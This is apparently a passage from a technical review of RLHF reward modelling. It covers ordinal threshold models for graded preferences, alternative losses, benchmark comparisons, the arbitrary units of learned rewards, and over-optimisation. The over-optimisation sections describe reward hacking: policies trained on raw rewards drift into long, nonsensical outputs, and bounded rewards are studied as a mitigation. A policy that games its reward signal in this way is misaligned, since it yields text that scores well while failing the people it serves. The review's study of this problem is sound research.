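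To discourage noncommittal ratings, Wang and colleagues required HelpSteer2's raters to choose the better response unless both were invalid. The ties in that dataset come from averaging the scores of raters who disagreed, so a zero usually indicates disagreement rather than two equally good responses. Ties and near-ties also become more common as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second-generation language models, reports that the share of comparisons labelled "negligibly better" or "unsure" grew as the chat model got better.

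### Several degrees of preference

A scale with three strengths of preference on each side and a tie in the middle has seven labels, so it needs six thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A pair with d = 1 then has an 18 per cent chance of "A much better", 20 per cent of "A better", 24 per cent of "A slightly better", 20 per cent of a tie and 18 per cent of a label that favours B.

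This model has a long history in statistics. Cattelan credits Agresti (1992) with adapting both the cumulative and the adjacent-category models to graded comparisons. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) covers a four-label version alongside the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models.

The thresholds in the example are symmetric around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that they must be if swapping the two responses reverses the label. At a difference of d, the chance of "A much better" is F(d − θ(3)), where θ(3) is the top threshold. At a difference of −d, the chance of "B much better" is F(d + θ(−3)), where θ(−3) is the bottom threshold. The swapping assumption makes these chances equal for every d, so θ(−3) = −θ(3). The same argument then applies to the next pair of thresholds inwards. Symmetry reduces the number of thresholds to learn from six to three.

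Afsharrad and colleagues also offer a version with free thresholds, which they motivate with loss aversion and other psychological asymmetries. These are weak reasons here, because "A much better" and "B much better" are the same judgement with the names exchanged, and which response gets called A is arbitrary.

The order in which raters see the responses is a better reason to expect asymmetry. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) compares this order effect with home advantage in sport and with playing White in chess, and notes that the usual treatment adds a constant to d. The constant moves all the thresholds by the same amount, so one extra parameter is enough. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may have favoured what they read last, or that stronger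 models may have written more of the second responses. Only a preference for the response read last would make the thresholds asymmetric.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) places Bradley–Terry, both tie models and the ordinal models in one family, whose predictions depend on the two responses only through the difference between their scores. Whatever its thresholds, every model in the family implies that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors, break this rule however finely raters grade them.

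### Three shortcuts

Developers who use preference strength have usually modified the Bradley–Terry loss instead of fitting thresholds. Below, d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The last column gives the push on d, which is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to d.

| Method | Loss | Push on d |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | −log F(d) | F(−d) |
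| Fixed margin m | −log F(d − m) | F(m − d) |
| Weight w | −w log F(d) | w × F(−d) |
| Soft label p | −p log F(d) − (1 − p) log F(−d) | p − F(d) |
| Ordered logit, strongest label | −log F(d − θ(3)) | F(θ(3) − d) |

Llama 2's developers used a fixed margin m for each label, with larger margins for stronger preferences. Typical values are 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". For the strongest label, this gives the same loss as the ordered logit, with the margin in place of the top threshold. For weaker labels the two losses differ. F(d − 1) corresponds to the probability of "slightly better" or anything stronger, so the margin loss implicitly treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better". As a result, a pair with that label never pulls d down, however large d becomes. The developer also has to choose the margins by hand,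 in reward units that have no meaning before training.

Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted loss with HelpSteer2, using weights of 3, 2 and 1. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair in the dataset three times, so one rater who says "much better" counts as much as three who say "slightly better". Suppose half the raters call A much better and half call B slightly better. Training settles at d = log 3, which under Bradley–Terry means that 75 per cent of raters prefer A, when only half do.

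With soft labels, the developer turns each grade into a probability p, for example 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four strengths. Afsharrad and colleagues trace the method to the developers of Apple's language models. The loss is lowest when F(d) = p, so these labels pull d towards 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Each grade therefore sets one fixed target for d, which the developer chooses without looking at the data.

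The next table shows the losses for a "significantly better" pair. The margin and weight are both 3, the soft label is 0.95, and the ordered logit uses the thresholds from the earlier example. The last column instead shows a "slightly better" pair with d = 4, a margin and weight of 1, and a soft label of 0.75.

| Push on d | d = −2 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 4 | "Slightly better", d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
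| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fixed margin | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Weighted | 2.64 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Soft label | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Ordered logit | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.18 | −0.89 |

The weighted loss acts mainly on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and its effect fades quickly once the ranking is right. The margin loss keeps widening the reward gap long after that, and on a strong label it behaves almost like the ordered logit. The losses differ most in the last column, where the model's reward gap is too large for a slight preference. The ordered logit shrinks the gap a lot, soft labels shrink it a little, and the other losses widen it slightly.

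Wang and colleagues defend the weighted loss with a similar comparison. When d is 1 and the label is "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 even though the ranking is correct, and they worry that a loss this high could drive the model away from correct predictions. But the loss pushes d higher on that pair, so any harm would have to fall on other pairs that share the same network weights. They also argue that raters make more mistakes when the preference is slight, so weighting by strength reduces the influence of errors. This is plausible, though weighting also makes a mistaken "much better" label count three times.

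### Evidence on the shortcuts

Strength labels carry information. The final helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* matched raters' preferences on 80.7 per cent of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5 per cent of "better" pairs, 60.9 per cent of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7 per cent of the rest. Adding a margin to the loss improved accuracy, mostly on pairs that were easy to tell apart. Overall accuracy was 62.9 per cent with a larger margin and 63.0 per cent with a smaller one. The larger margin also split the rewards into a high and a low cluster, as one would expect from a loss that keeps pushing pairs apart.

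On RewardBench, Wang and colleagues' weighted loss beat plain Bradley–Terry, but adding a margin brought no improvement. When they started from a model already trained on grades, the plain and margin losses scored 92.7 and 93.0, both below the weighted loss. The weighted loss led by only about a point each time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the weighted loss because of these results.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tried margins and soft labels on data without strength labels. On ambiguous pairs, soft labels did not help the reward model tell similar responses apart, while a margin helped slightly. Soft labels did reduce how much the model learned from incorrect and ambiguous preferences.

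### The wisdom of the crowd

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels as estimates of the true probability that one response is preferred. If seven of ten raters choose A, the label of 0.7 is measured from their votes. Turning one rater's "slightly better" into 0.75 is closer to a guess, but *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives a condition under which the guess does no harm.

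Let Z be the number that stands for a label, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The condition is that for every pair

average of Z across raters = P(A is better)

where the probability on the right is the share of the whole population that prefers A. The paper calls this the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were far out, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

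The loss is the soft-label loss with Z in place of p. It is linear in Z, so with unlimited data only the average label affects what the model learns, and any two labelling scales that satisfy the condition lead to the same rewards. With limited data, finer scales help because their labels vary less around the average. Suppose 80 per cent of the population prefers A. Raters with two labels must choose A 80 per cent of the time, and the variance of Z is 0.16. If they can also call a tie, they can meet the condition by choosing A 60 per cent of the time and a tie 40 per cent, which cuts the variance to 0.06. With five labels it can fall to 0.01. The paper proves more generally that finer labels never increase a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

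The researchers used a strong reward model with 27 billion parameters to set the "true" probabilities for about 80,000 pairs, then sampled labels that satisfied the condition exactly. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label.

| RewardBench accuracy, per cent | Two labels | Three labels | Five labels | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 76.7 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
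| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 82.4 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie label. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset hardly changed. In a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, replacing a quarter to three quarters of them with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than two points, so a tie was about as useful for training as a pair with a preferred response. Training only on ties failed because a constant reward fits them perfectly.

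These results show that finer labels help when the condition holds, but not that people's labels satisfy it. Suppose everyone in the population finds A slightly better than B. The probability that A is better is 1, but every label is 0.75, because ordinary labels record how strong a preference is rather than how many people share it. The paper's solution is to change the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population would prefer this response. Raters would then be predicting other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

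Learning the thresholds, by contrast, lets the data determine what "slightly better" means, but it requires assuming a shape for the noise and the same thresholds for every pair. The two approaches can also imply different distances between rewards. In the Rao–Kupper example with t = 1, counting a tie as half a win turns a latent difference of 1 into 0.80 and a difference of 2 into 1.67. Since 1.67 is more than twice 0.80, no single set of rewards can satisfy both models across a chain of responses, and with enough data, one could tell which model fits better.

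The paper rejects the Rao–Kupper model for reward modelling, arguing that a reward model does not need to predict ties, that the width of the band is one more setting to tune, and that a five-label version would need three such settings. The last two objections are much weaker if training learns the thresholds along with the rewards.

### Learned thresholds on two benchmarks

Afsharrad and colleagues did this in the experiments already described for the all-threshold loss. Their base models were Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two HelpSteer datasets, both with labels from −3 to 3. They compared six methods: the three shortcuts, the all-threshold loss, and the ordered logit with either symmetric or free thresholds. The benchmarks were RewardBench and RM-Bench, which is designed around subtle errors and differences of style. With three base models, two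 datasets and two benchmarks, each method was tested in twelve settings. The table averages the overall scores across base models and datasets.

| Method | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Settings in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 63.8 | 78.5 | 7 |
| Weighted loss | 62.0 | 76.8 | 2 |
| Fixed margin | 62.8 | 75.4 | 1 |
| All-threshold loss | 60.7 | 75.3 | 1 |
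| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 60.1 | 75.1 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 59.9 | 73.8 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit performed best on average, about 2 points ahead of the weighted loss. Three of its seven wins were by less than one point. Its largest lead over the shortcuts was 4.1 points, for Llama trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench. Its largest deficit was 3.9 points, for Zephyr with the same dataset and benchmark, where soft labels won. On RM-Bench's code questions, almost every model scored close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

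The other two ordinal methods did worse on average than the margin and weighted losses, so it is hard to attribute the symmetric version's success to the thresholds themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues take that success as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but the free version can also represent symmetric thresholds and has only three more parameters in a network of billions. Overfitting three parameters to thousands of pairs should not cause a 3.5-point drop. Unstable training or luck is a more likely cause, and each method had only one run per setting. Checking where the free thresholds ended up would test symmetry directly.

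The tuning also slightly favoured the ordinal methods. These methods need a penalty on large thresholds, because otherwise rewards and thresholds can grow together without limit. The researchers adjusted the strength of this penalty for each model and dataset, and they excluded checkpoints saved while the thresholds were changing rapidly.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how well the symmetric model predicts the strength of a preference. On HelpSteer3's validation data, they report that it predicted about 55 per cent of labels exactly and about 85 per cent within one level. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, it predicted 29.7 per cent exactly, 72.5 per cent within one level and 92.9 per cent within two. Always predicting a tie would be exactly right on about 22 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs and within one level on about 55 per cent. The model predicted 60.2 per cent of labels exactly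 on its training pairs, so much of what it learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs. It still did better than thresholds fitted to finished reward models.

### The size of mistakes

A reward model's error margin on a wrongly ranked pair is the amount by which the worse response outscores the better one. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric ordered logit with plain Bradley–Terry, both built on Llama and trained on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, Bradley–Terry made 433 errors, with an average margin of 3.83 and a maximum of about 20. The ordered logit made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.50 and a maximum of about 2.5. They conclude that the ordinal model's mistakes are 87 per cent less severe and confined to ambiguous cases.

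The error counts are informative, but the margins aren't directly comparable because the two models' rewards are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds limits the size of the ordered logit's rewards, while Bradley–Terry had no comparable constraint. Dividing every Bradley–Terry reward by 7.6 would bring its average margin to 0.50 without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each model's error margins by its margins on correctly ranked pairs, or convert both models' margins to probabilities.

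The count of 282 errors also seems inconsistent with the paper's benchmark table. It is 9.4 per cent of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, but the table lists error rates for this configuration of 5.9 per cent on chat, 27.2 on hard chat, 10.3 on safety and 19.6 on reasoning. Only the chat rate is below 9.4 per cent. The error analysis may have used a different training run.

### Noisy labels

Thresholds should be able to absorb some systematic errors. Suppose every rater's label moves one step towards A, so that a tie becomes "A slightly better". The chance of a new label at or below k is then the chance of an old label at or below k − 1, which is F(θ(k − 1) − d). The same rewards fit the new labels as well as the old ones if each threshold takes the value of the one below it. The shift loses only the distinction between "A better" and "A much better", which merge at the top of the scale.

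But this works only with free thresholds, because the shifted thresholds are no longer symmetric around zero. Symmetric thresholds can absorb a different error, in which raters exaggerate every preference by one step, whichever response they prefer.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested neither. They moved each selected label one step up or down at random, which they call systematic shift noise, and also tried replacing labels with random ones. They trained only the symmetric ordered logit, with Llama and HelpSteer2.

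| RewardBench average by share of labels changed, per cent | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step up or down | 84.3 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 80.8 | 84.6 |
| Random replacement | 84.3 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 53.2 |

Moving every label one step in a random direction did no visible harm. The researchers credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the bias, but random steps in both directions introduce no bias to absorb. The noise is also milder than "100 per cent corruption" suggests, because a one-step move never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. It turns half of the slight preferences into ties (about one label in six in HelpSteer2) and turns existing ties into slight preferences in a random direction. The noise might not have harmed plain Bradley–Terry either, but the researchers did not test that model or any of the shortcuts on the noisy labels.

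Random replacement destroys the direction as well as the strength. Even so, the model still scored 75.7 per cent with half its labels replaced.

The top row of the table is mainly useful for showing how much scores vary by chance. Changing all the labels cannot be better for a model than changing three quarters of them, yet it scored 3.8 points higher. This difference is about twice the symmetric ordered logit's average lead over the weighted loss. Repeating the twelve settings with several random seeds would show whether that lead is real.

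## The unit of the learned reward and its effect on policy optimisation

An ordered logit trained on graded comparisons might give two responses to the same prompt rewards of 1.4 and 0.4. Only the difference of 1 is estimated from the raters' labels, so the 1.4 has no meaning on its own. The unit of that difference can change with the raters, the noise model or the training settings, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to it.

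### What the labels determine

With noise of size σ, the threshold model is

P(grade ≤ k) = F((θ(k) − s) / σ)

The predicted probabilities stay the same if we add 10 to every score and threshold, or multiply the scores, thresholds and σ by 3. By convention σ is set to 1, so the data determine the distances between scores in units of rating noise.

The unit of the learned reward depends first on the assumed noise distribution. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, while standard normal noise has a standard deviation of 1. When fitted to the same grades, an ordered logit therefore gives scores about 1.7 times as large as those from an ordered probit.

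The unit of the learned reward also depends on how noisy the raters' judgements are. If clearer instructions halve the noise, every reward gap doubles, even though no response has improved. Averaging the independent judgements of four raters has roughly the same effect. This assumes that the noise is equal for every response. If raters disagree more about some responses than others, rankings can reverse.

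Graded comparisons also don't fix the reward's zero point. The thresholds apply to the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every reward for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every reward for another would not change any prediction. Single grades make rewards more comparable across prompts because all prompts share one set of thresholds. A reward far above the top threshold means the response would probably get a 5 on any prompt, as long as raters hold all prompts to the same standard.

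This matters for pooled rejection sampling, because comparisons within prompts give no direct evidence for ranking responses to different prompts. If the rewards are still comparable across prompts, that is because of how the network generalises.

### Rewards that grow without limit

Setting σ to 1 does not fix the unit of the reward when the model fits its training labels too well. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for both of their ordinal losses. Suppose the score for every training label lies between the correct two thresholds. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a number c greater than 1, while leaving the noise unchanged, then lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as c grows, so no finite solution minimises it.

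For the likelihood, the proof is short. Let a be the distance from the score up to the next threshold and b the distance down to the one below. After multiplication by c, the probability of the label is

F(ca) + F(cb) − 1

When a and b are both positive, both terms rise with c. When the score lies outside its segment, one of the distances is negative, and the loss grows in proportion to c when c is large.

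The table shows this for a segment of width 1, with one score at its midpoint and a second score half a unit outside it.

| Multiplier c | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for the score in the middle | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Loss for the score outside | 1.63 | 1.51 | 2.15 | 3.05 | 5.01 |
| Total for nine in the middle and one outside | 14.3 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

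With one misplaced label in ten, the total is lowest near c = 6. Without that label, the total would keep falling as c increased, so the labels that the model gets wrong keep its rewards finite.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier point that rescaling scores, thresholds and noise together changes no prediction, because here the noise stays fixed. Enlarging only the scores and thresholds has the same effect as shrinking the noise. If a model places every label correctly, the best-fitting noise level is zero, so distances measured in units of the noise become infinite.

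Statisticians call this problem perfect separation when it occurs in logistic regression. If everyone over 60 in a dataset has a disease and nobody younger does, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated effect of age has no finite value. Bradley–Terry training is a logistic regression on reward differences and has the same weakness. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give the simplest case, in which one response always beats another and the best fit requires an infinite gap between their rewards. This can happen even when the population is divided. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A 51 per cent of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

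Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds by λ times the sum of their squares. They trained Llama on HelpSteer3 with λ at 0, 0.1 and 1. Without the penalty, thresholds and rewards grew throughout training. With λ at 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ at 0.1, they moved in jumps between stable periods before settling. These runs illustrate the theorem but do not quite meet its condition, since a model of this kind placed only about 85 per cent of its HelpSteer3 training labels in exactly the right segment. Rewards can keep growing as long as the network keeps fitting more labels.

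The penalty limits the rewards only indirectly, through the thresholds. The reward gap for a "slightly better" pair has to stay between two thresholds, so it shrinks when they shrink. A pair with the strongest label has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the thresholds never move. Afsharrad and colleagues state that the penalty ensures a finite solution, but with a flexible network it ensures only that the thresholds are finite, not the rewards at the ends of the scale. In their penalised runs, however, the average rewards stayed within about four units of zero.

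Penalising the rewards themselves closes this gap. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses a squared penalty, which also pulls the rewards towards zero and so fixes the origin that comparisons leave undetermined. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a penalty that rules out preference probabilities of exactly 1 and slows the growth of the reward difference as the probability approaches 1.

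Any such penalty helps set the reward's unit. The best values of λ in Afsharrad and colleagues' search ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset, so even reward models from the same paper can have different units. The researchers selected checkpoints by how often the preferred response got the higher reward, which doesn't depend on the unit, so the selection did nothing to keep the unit constant.

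### From reward gaps to odds

In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the optimiser looks for the policy p that maximises the average of

r(y) − β log[p(y) / q(y)]

over the policy's own responses y. Here r is the reward, q is the reference policy from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

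Lambert derives the best policy in a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log[p(y)/q(y)] − r(y)/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

log[p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The values of q(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z. This changes the objective only by a constant, because Z depends on the prompt and not on the policy. The remaining expression is the KL divergence between p and the rescaled distribution. It is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

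p(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels:

odds of A over B = reference odds × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

With β at 0.5 and a reward gap of 1 between two responses, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(2), or 7.4. If the unit changes so that the gap becomes 2, the factor is exp(4), or 55. Replacing an ordered probit with an ordered logit would raise the factor from 7.4 to about 30. The arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the odds, because a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

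Only the reward divided by β matters, so an engineer can offset a doubling of the rewards by doubling β. But new raters, a different λ or a few more passes through the data can change the unit without anyone noticing, and a value of β that used to keep the policy close to the reference may then let it drift much further away.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that when the reward gap between two responses is infinite, the optimal policy never produces the losing one, however large the weight β on the drift penalty. They argue that RLHF usually avoids this problem because engineers regularise the reward model and it underfits the data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lacks this protection because it trains the policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

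Some optimisers also rescale the rewards. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by 700 therefore doesn't change the normalised rewards. But a group with expected grades between 4.98 and 5.00 has as much influence as a group with grades between 1 and 5, even if the small differences are mostly error.

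### Choosing a target

The reward from a fitted threshold model can be the latent score, the expected grade, or the probability that the grade passes a chosen threshold. With shared thresholds, all three rank responses identically, but reinforcement learning would produce a different policy from each.

The table uses an ordered logit with thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 0. To make the comparison fair, each target has its own β, chosen so that raising the latent score from −2 to 2 multiplies the odds by 55.

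| Target | Value at score −2 | At score 2 | At score 6 | Odds factor, −2 to 2 | Odds factor, 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent score | −2 | 2 | 6 | 55 | 55 |
| Expected grade | 2.62 | 4.81 | 5.00 | 55 | 1.4 |
| Probability of a 5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Probability of at least a 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 55 | 1.2 |

The last column shows that the incentive to improve nearly disappears at the top of the scale for every target except the latent score, and tuning β cannot fix this.

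Some of the differences that the expected grade compresses are real. As the score rises from 2 to 6, the share of raters who give a 5 rises from 88 per cent to almost 100, a difference that a few dozen raters could detect, yet the expected grade rises by only 0.19. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this kind of compression slows policy optimisation. If the rewards of a policy's responses vary little, both the learned reward and true quality improve slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks the responses. The variation depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for a weak policy can give nearly equal rewards to all of a strong policy's responses.

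The latent score avoids the compression but can extend far beyond the range in which raters distinguished responses. In an ordered logit, raising the chance of a top grade from 99 to 99.6 per cent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 73. Detecting the first improvement reliably would take more than 1,000 raters per response. How much that improvement counts also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. With normal noise, it would count only 57 per cent as much as the second. Differences in latent score at the top of the scale therefore come mostly from the noise assumption and the network's extrapolation, and the optimiser pushes the policy towards whatever text scores highest there.

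A bounded reward limits how much training can change the odds between two responses. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds can change by a factor of at most exp(1/β), or 7.4 when β is 0.5. For the expected grade on a five-point scale, the limit is exp(4/β), or about 3,000 for the same β, and for the latent score there is no limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore propose a bounded reward, the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy. Suppose that policy produces only two responses, equally often, and one always beats the other. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. With β at 0.5, training then changes the odds by a factor of 2.7, whereas the latent score would make them infinite. They tested their method on simple numerical examples, not on language models.

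### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores well on new prompts, but the score no longer measures what people want. In an experiment Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against only one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

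Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, provide the most direct evidence on whether a bounded reward delays this. For each prompt, they take a reference response written by the starting model and subtract its reward from that of the new response. They then apply the logistic function to the difference. Under Bradley–Terry, the result is the probability that the new response beats the reference. In threshold-model terms, it is the probability of passing a threshold that the reference response sets for each prompt.

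The main experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model. The reward model was trained on preferences without strength labels and ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. The table gives results after one pass through the data. A language-model judge compared each policy with the starting model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no change. The win rates are adjusted for length. The starting model's responses averaged 899 in length.

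| Reward passed to the optimiser | Win rate, per cent | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1 | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of the probability of beating a high-scoring reference | 47.6 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0 | 1,159 |
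| Probability of beating a reference response | 70.8 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw reward severely degraded the policy. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the policy responded to a request for slides about chip design in aerospace with a nonsensical string of technical words.

Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed, probably because its bounds move with the running mean, which rises as the policy produces higher-scoring text. Fu and colleagues got better results by capping the raw reward at a fixed value, and lower caps gave higher win rates.

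The table does not cleanly separate the effect of the reward's shape from that of its unit. All the runs appear to have used the same drift penalty, with β at 0.005. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so rescaling to that range made the penalty at least twice as strong relative to the reward as standardising did. The logistic function has a similar effect, because its slope never exceeds one quarter. In a separate test on the raw reward, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the final reward and improved the win rate. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each kind of reward.

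Other results suggest that the shape of the reward transformation matters. When training continued for a second pass, the win rate fell with the linearly rescaled reward but not with the probability of beating a reference. The logistic function also worked much worse when Fu and colleagues applied it without subtracting a reference reward. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so without a reference, the steep part of the logistic curve can fall anywhere on the reward scale. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten.

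They also found that the predicted probability of beating the reference followed the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened. Under Bradley–Terry, 0.8 corresponds to a reward lead of log 4, or about 1.4 units, so for this reward model, any lead beyond that indicated little about quality.

The benefit of the bounded reward varied in further experiments with other base models and optimisers. Under PPO, the win rates of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model eventually collapsed with the raw reward but stayed stable with the bounded one. A Qwen model's win rate did not collapse with either reward. Under GRPO, the Llama model's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw reward and ended near 0.62 with the bounded one, while the Qwen model finished slightly higher with the raw reward, at 0.84 against 0.81. DPO reached about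 0.74 on the Llama model, higher than GRPO with either reward.

Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect under GRPO to the critic, a second network in PPO that predicts future reward. Very large rewards make those predictions unstable, and GRPO has no critic. Another possible explanation is GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group. If every response in a group has a probability between 0.97 and 0.99 of beating the reference, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences and undoes much of the flattening.

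Their theoretical argument adds little. They prove that with bounded rewards the variance of the total future reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards, but the main experiments used a γ of 0.999, which makes this limit one million. They acknowledge that the bounded reward barely improves the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that quality stays high for longer, so engineers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

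None of these runs used a reward model trained on graded labels, and Afsharrad and colleagues, who did train such a model, did not use it to train policies. The experiments therefore support bounded rewards in general but do not show whether an ordinal model's expected grade would work better than its latent score.

Selection without training involves a similar compromise. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses soft best-of-N sampling, which makes high-reward responses more likely to be chosen but does not always choose the highest. If the reward model is correct, the paper's bounds favour always taking the top response. If it has errors, an intermediate setting balances those errors against the expected gain in true reward. Soft selection uses the differences between rewards, so it depends on their unit, unlike ordinary best-of-N sampling.

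### Adding rewards in different units

Developers often train separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, and add their outputs. If both rewards are latent scores, the sum treats one unit of noise in helpfulness ratings as worth one unit of noise in safety ratings, which has no particular justification.

In the example below, a response passes on a quality if a rater's latent score for that quality is above 0. For the last column, we assume that the noise in the two kinds of rating is logistic and independent.

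| | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum if helpfulness noise halves | Probability of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response G | 6 | −2 | 4 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Response H | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.78 |

The two responses tie on the original sum, although most raters would call G unsafe. If the helpfulness raters become twice as consistent, the helpfulness scores double and G wins easily, even though nobody's opinion of its safety has changed. Weights on the two rewards can correct for this, but, like β, they need resetting whenever a unit changes.

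The probability of passing both thresholds is higher for H in either case, because extra helpfulness cannot make up for a failure on safety. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the separate probabilities, so developers can still add rewards. Fu and colleagues credit this log-probability transformation to a 2024 paper by Zihao Wang and others, who designed it for combining rewards. The 47.6 per cent in the earlier table comes from applying the transformation to a single reward, so it does not show how well the transformation combines rewards.

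A combined reward also gives the policy more to exploit. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each component added to shape the reward creates a new way to exploit it. Bounding each component before adding it at least limits how much the policy can gain from any one of them.

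## Comparing averages when some responses divide raters more than others

The threshold models described so far give every response the same spread, which assumes that raters disagree as much about a bland answer as about a provocative one. When each response has its own spread, an ordinal model can reverse the order that the grades give responses A and B, and mildly stretching the latent scale can restore it.

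### A and B with their own spreads

If the thresholds are at −3, −2, −1 and 0, a normal curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 reproduces A's grade percentages, and one with mean 1 and standard deviation 3 reproduces B's. B has the higher average latent score, even though more raters placed A than B above each threshold.

| Latent score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
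| Share of A's scores above it, per cent | 100 | 99 | 93 | 69 | 31 | 7 | 1 |
| Share of B's scores above it, per cent | 91 | 84 | 75 | 63 | 50 | 37 | 25 |

The first four columns are the thresholds, where the grades determine the shares. The shares in the last three columns come only from the normal curves, because raters could not give more than a 5. The curves cross at 0.25, just beyond the last threshold.

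The model reaches this result by extrapolating a trend. Measured as a distance on a standard normal curve, A's lead is 2.17 at the lowest threshold, then 1.50, 0.83 and 0.17 at the next three. It falls by two thirds of a unit each time, and the model assumes that it keeps falling above the top threshold, where B takes the lead.

B's higher average depends on this assumption. With the normal curves, the average latent score is 1.0 among raters who gave A a 5 and 2.8 among those who gave B a 5. If the latter average were below 2.0, A would have the higher overall average, even though the grades would be the same.

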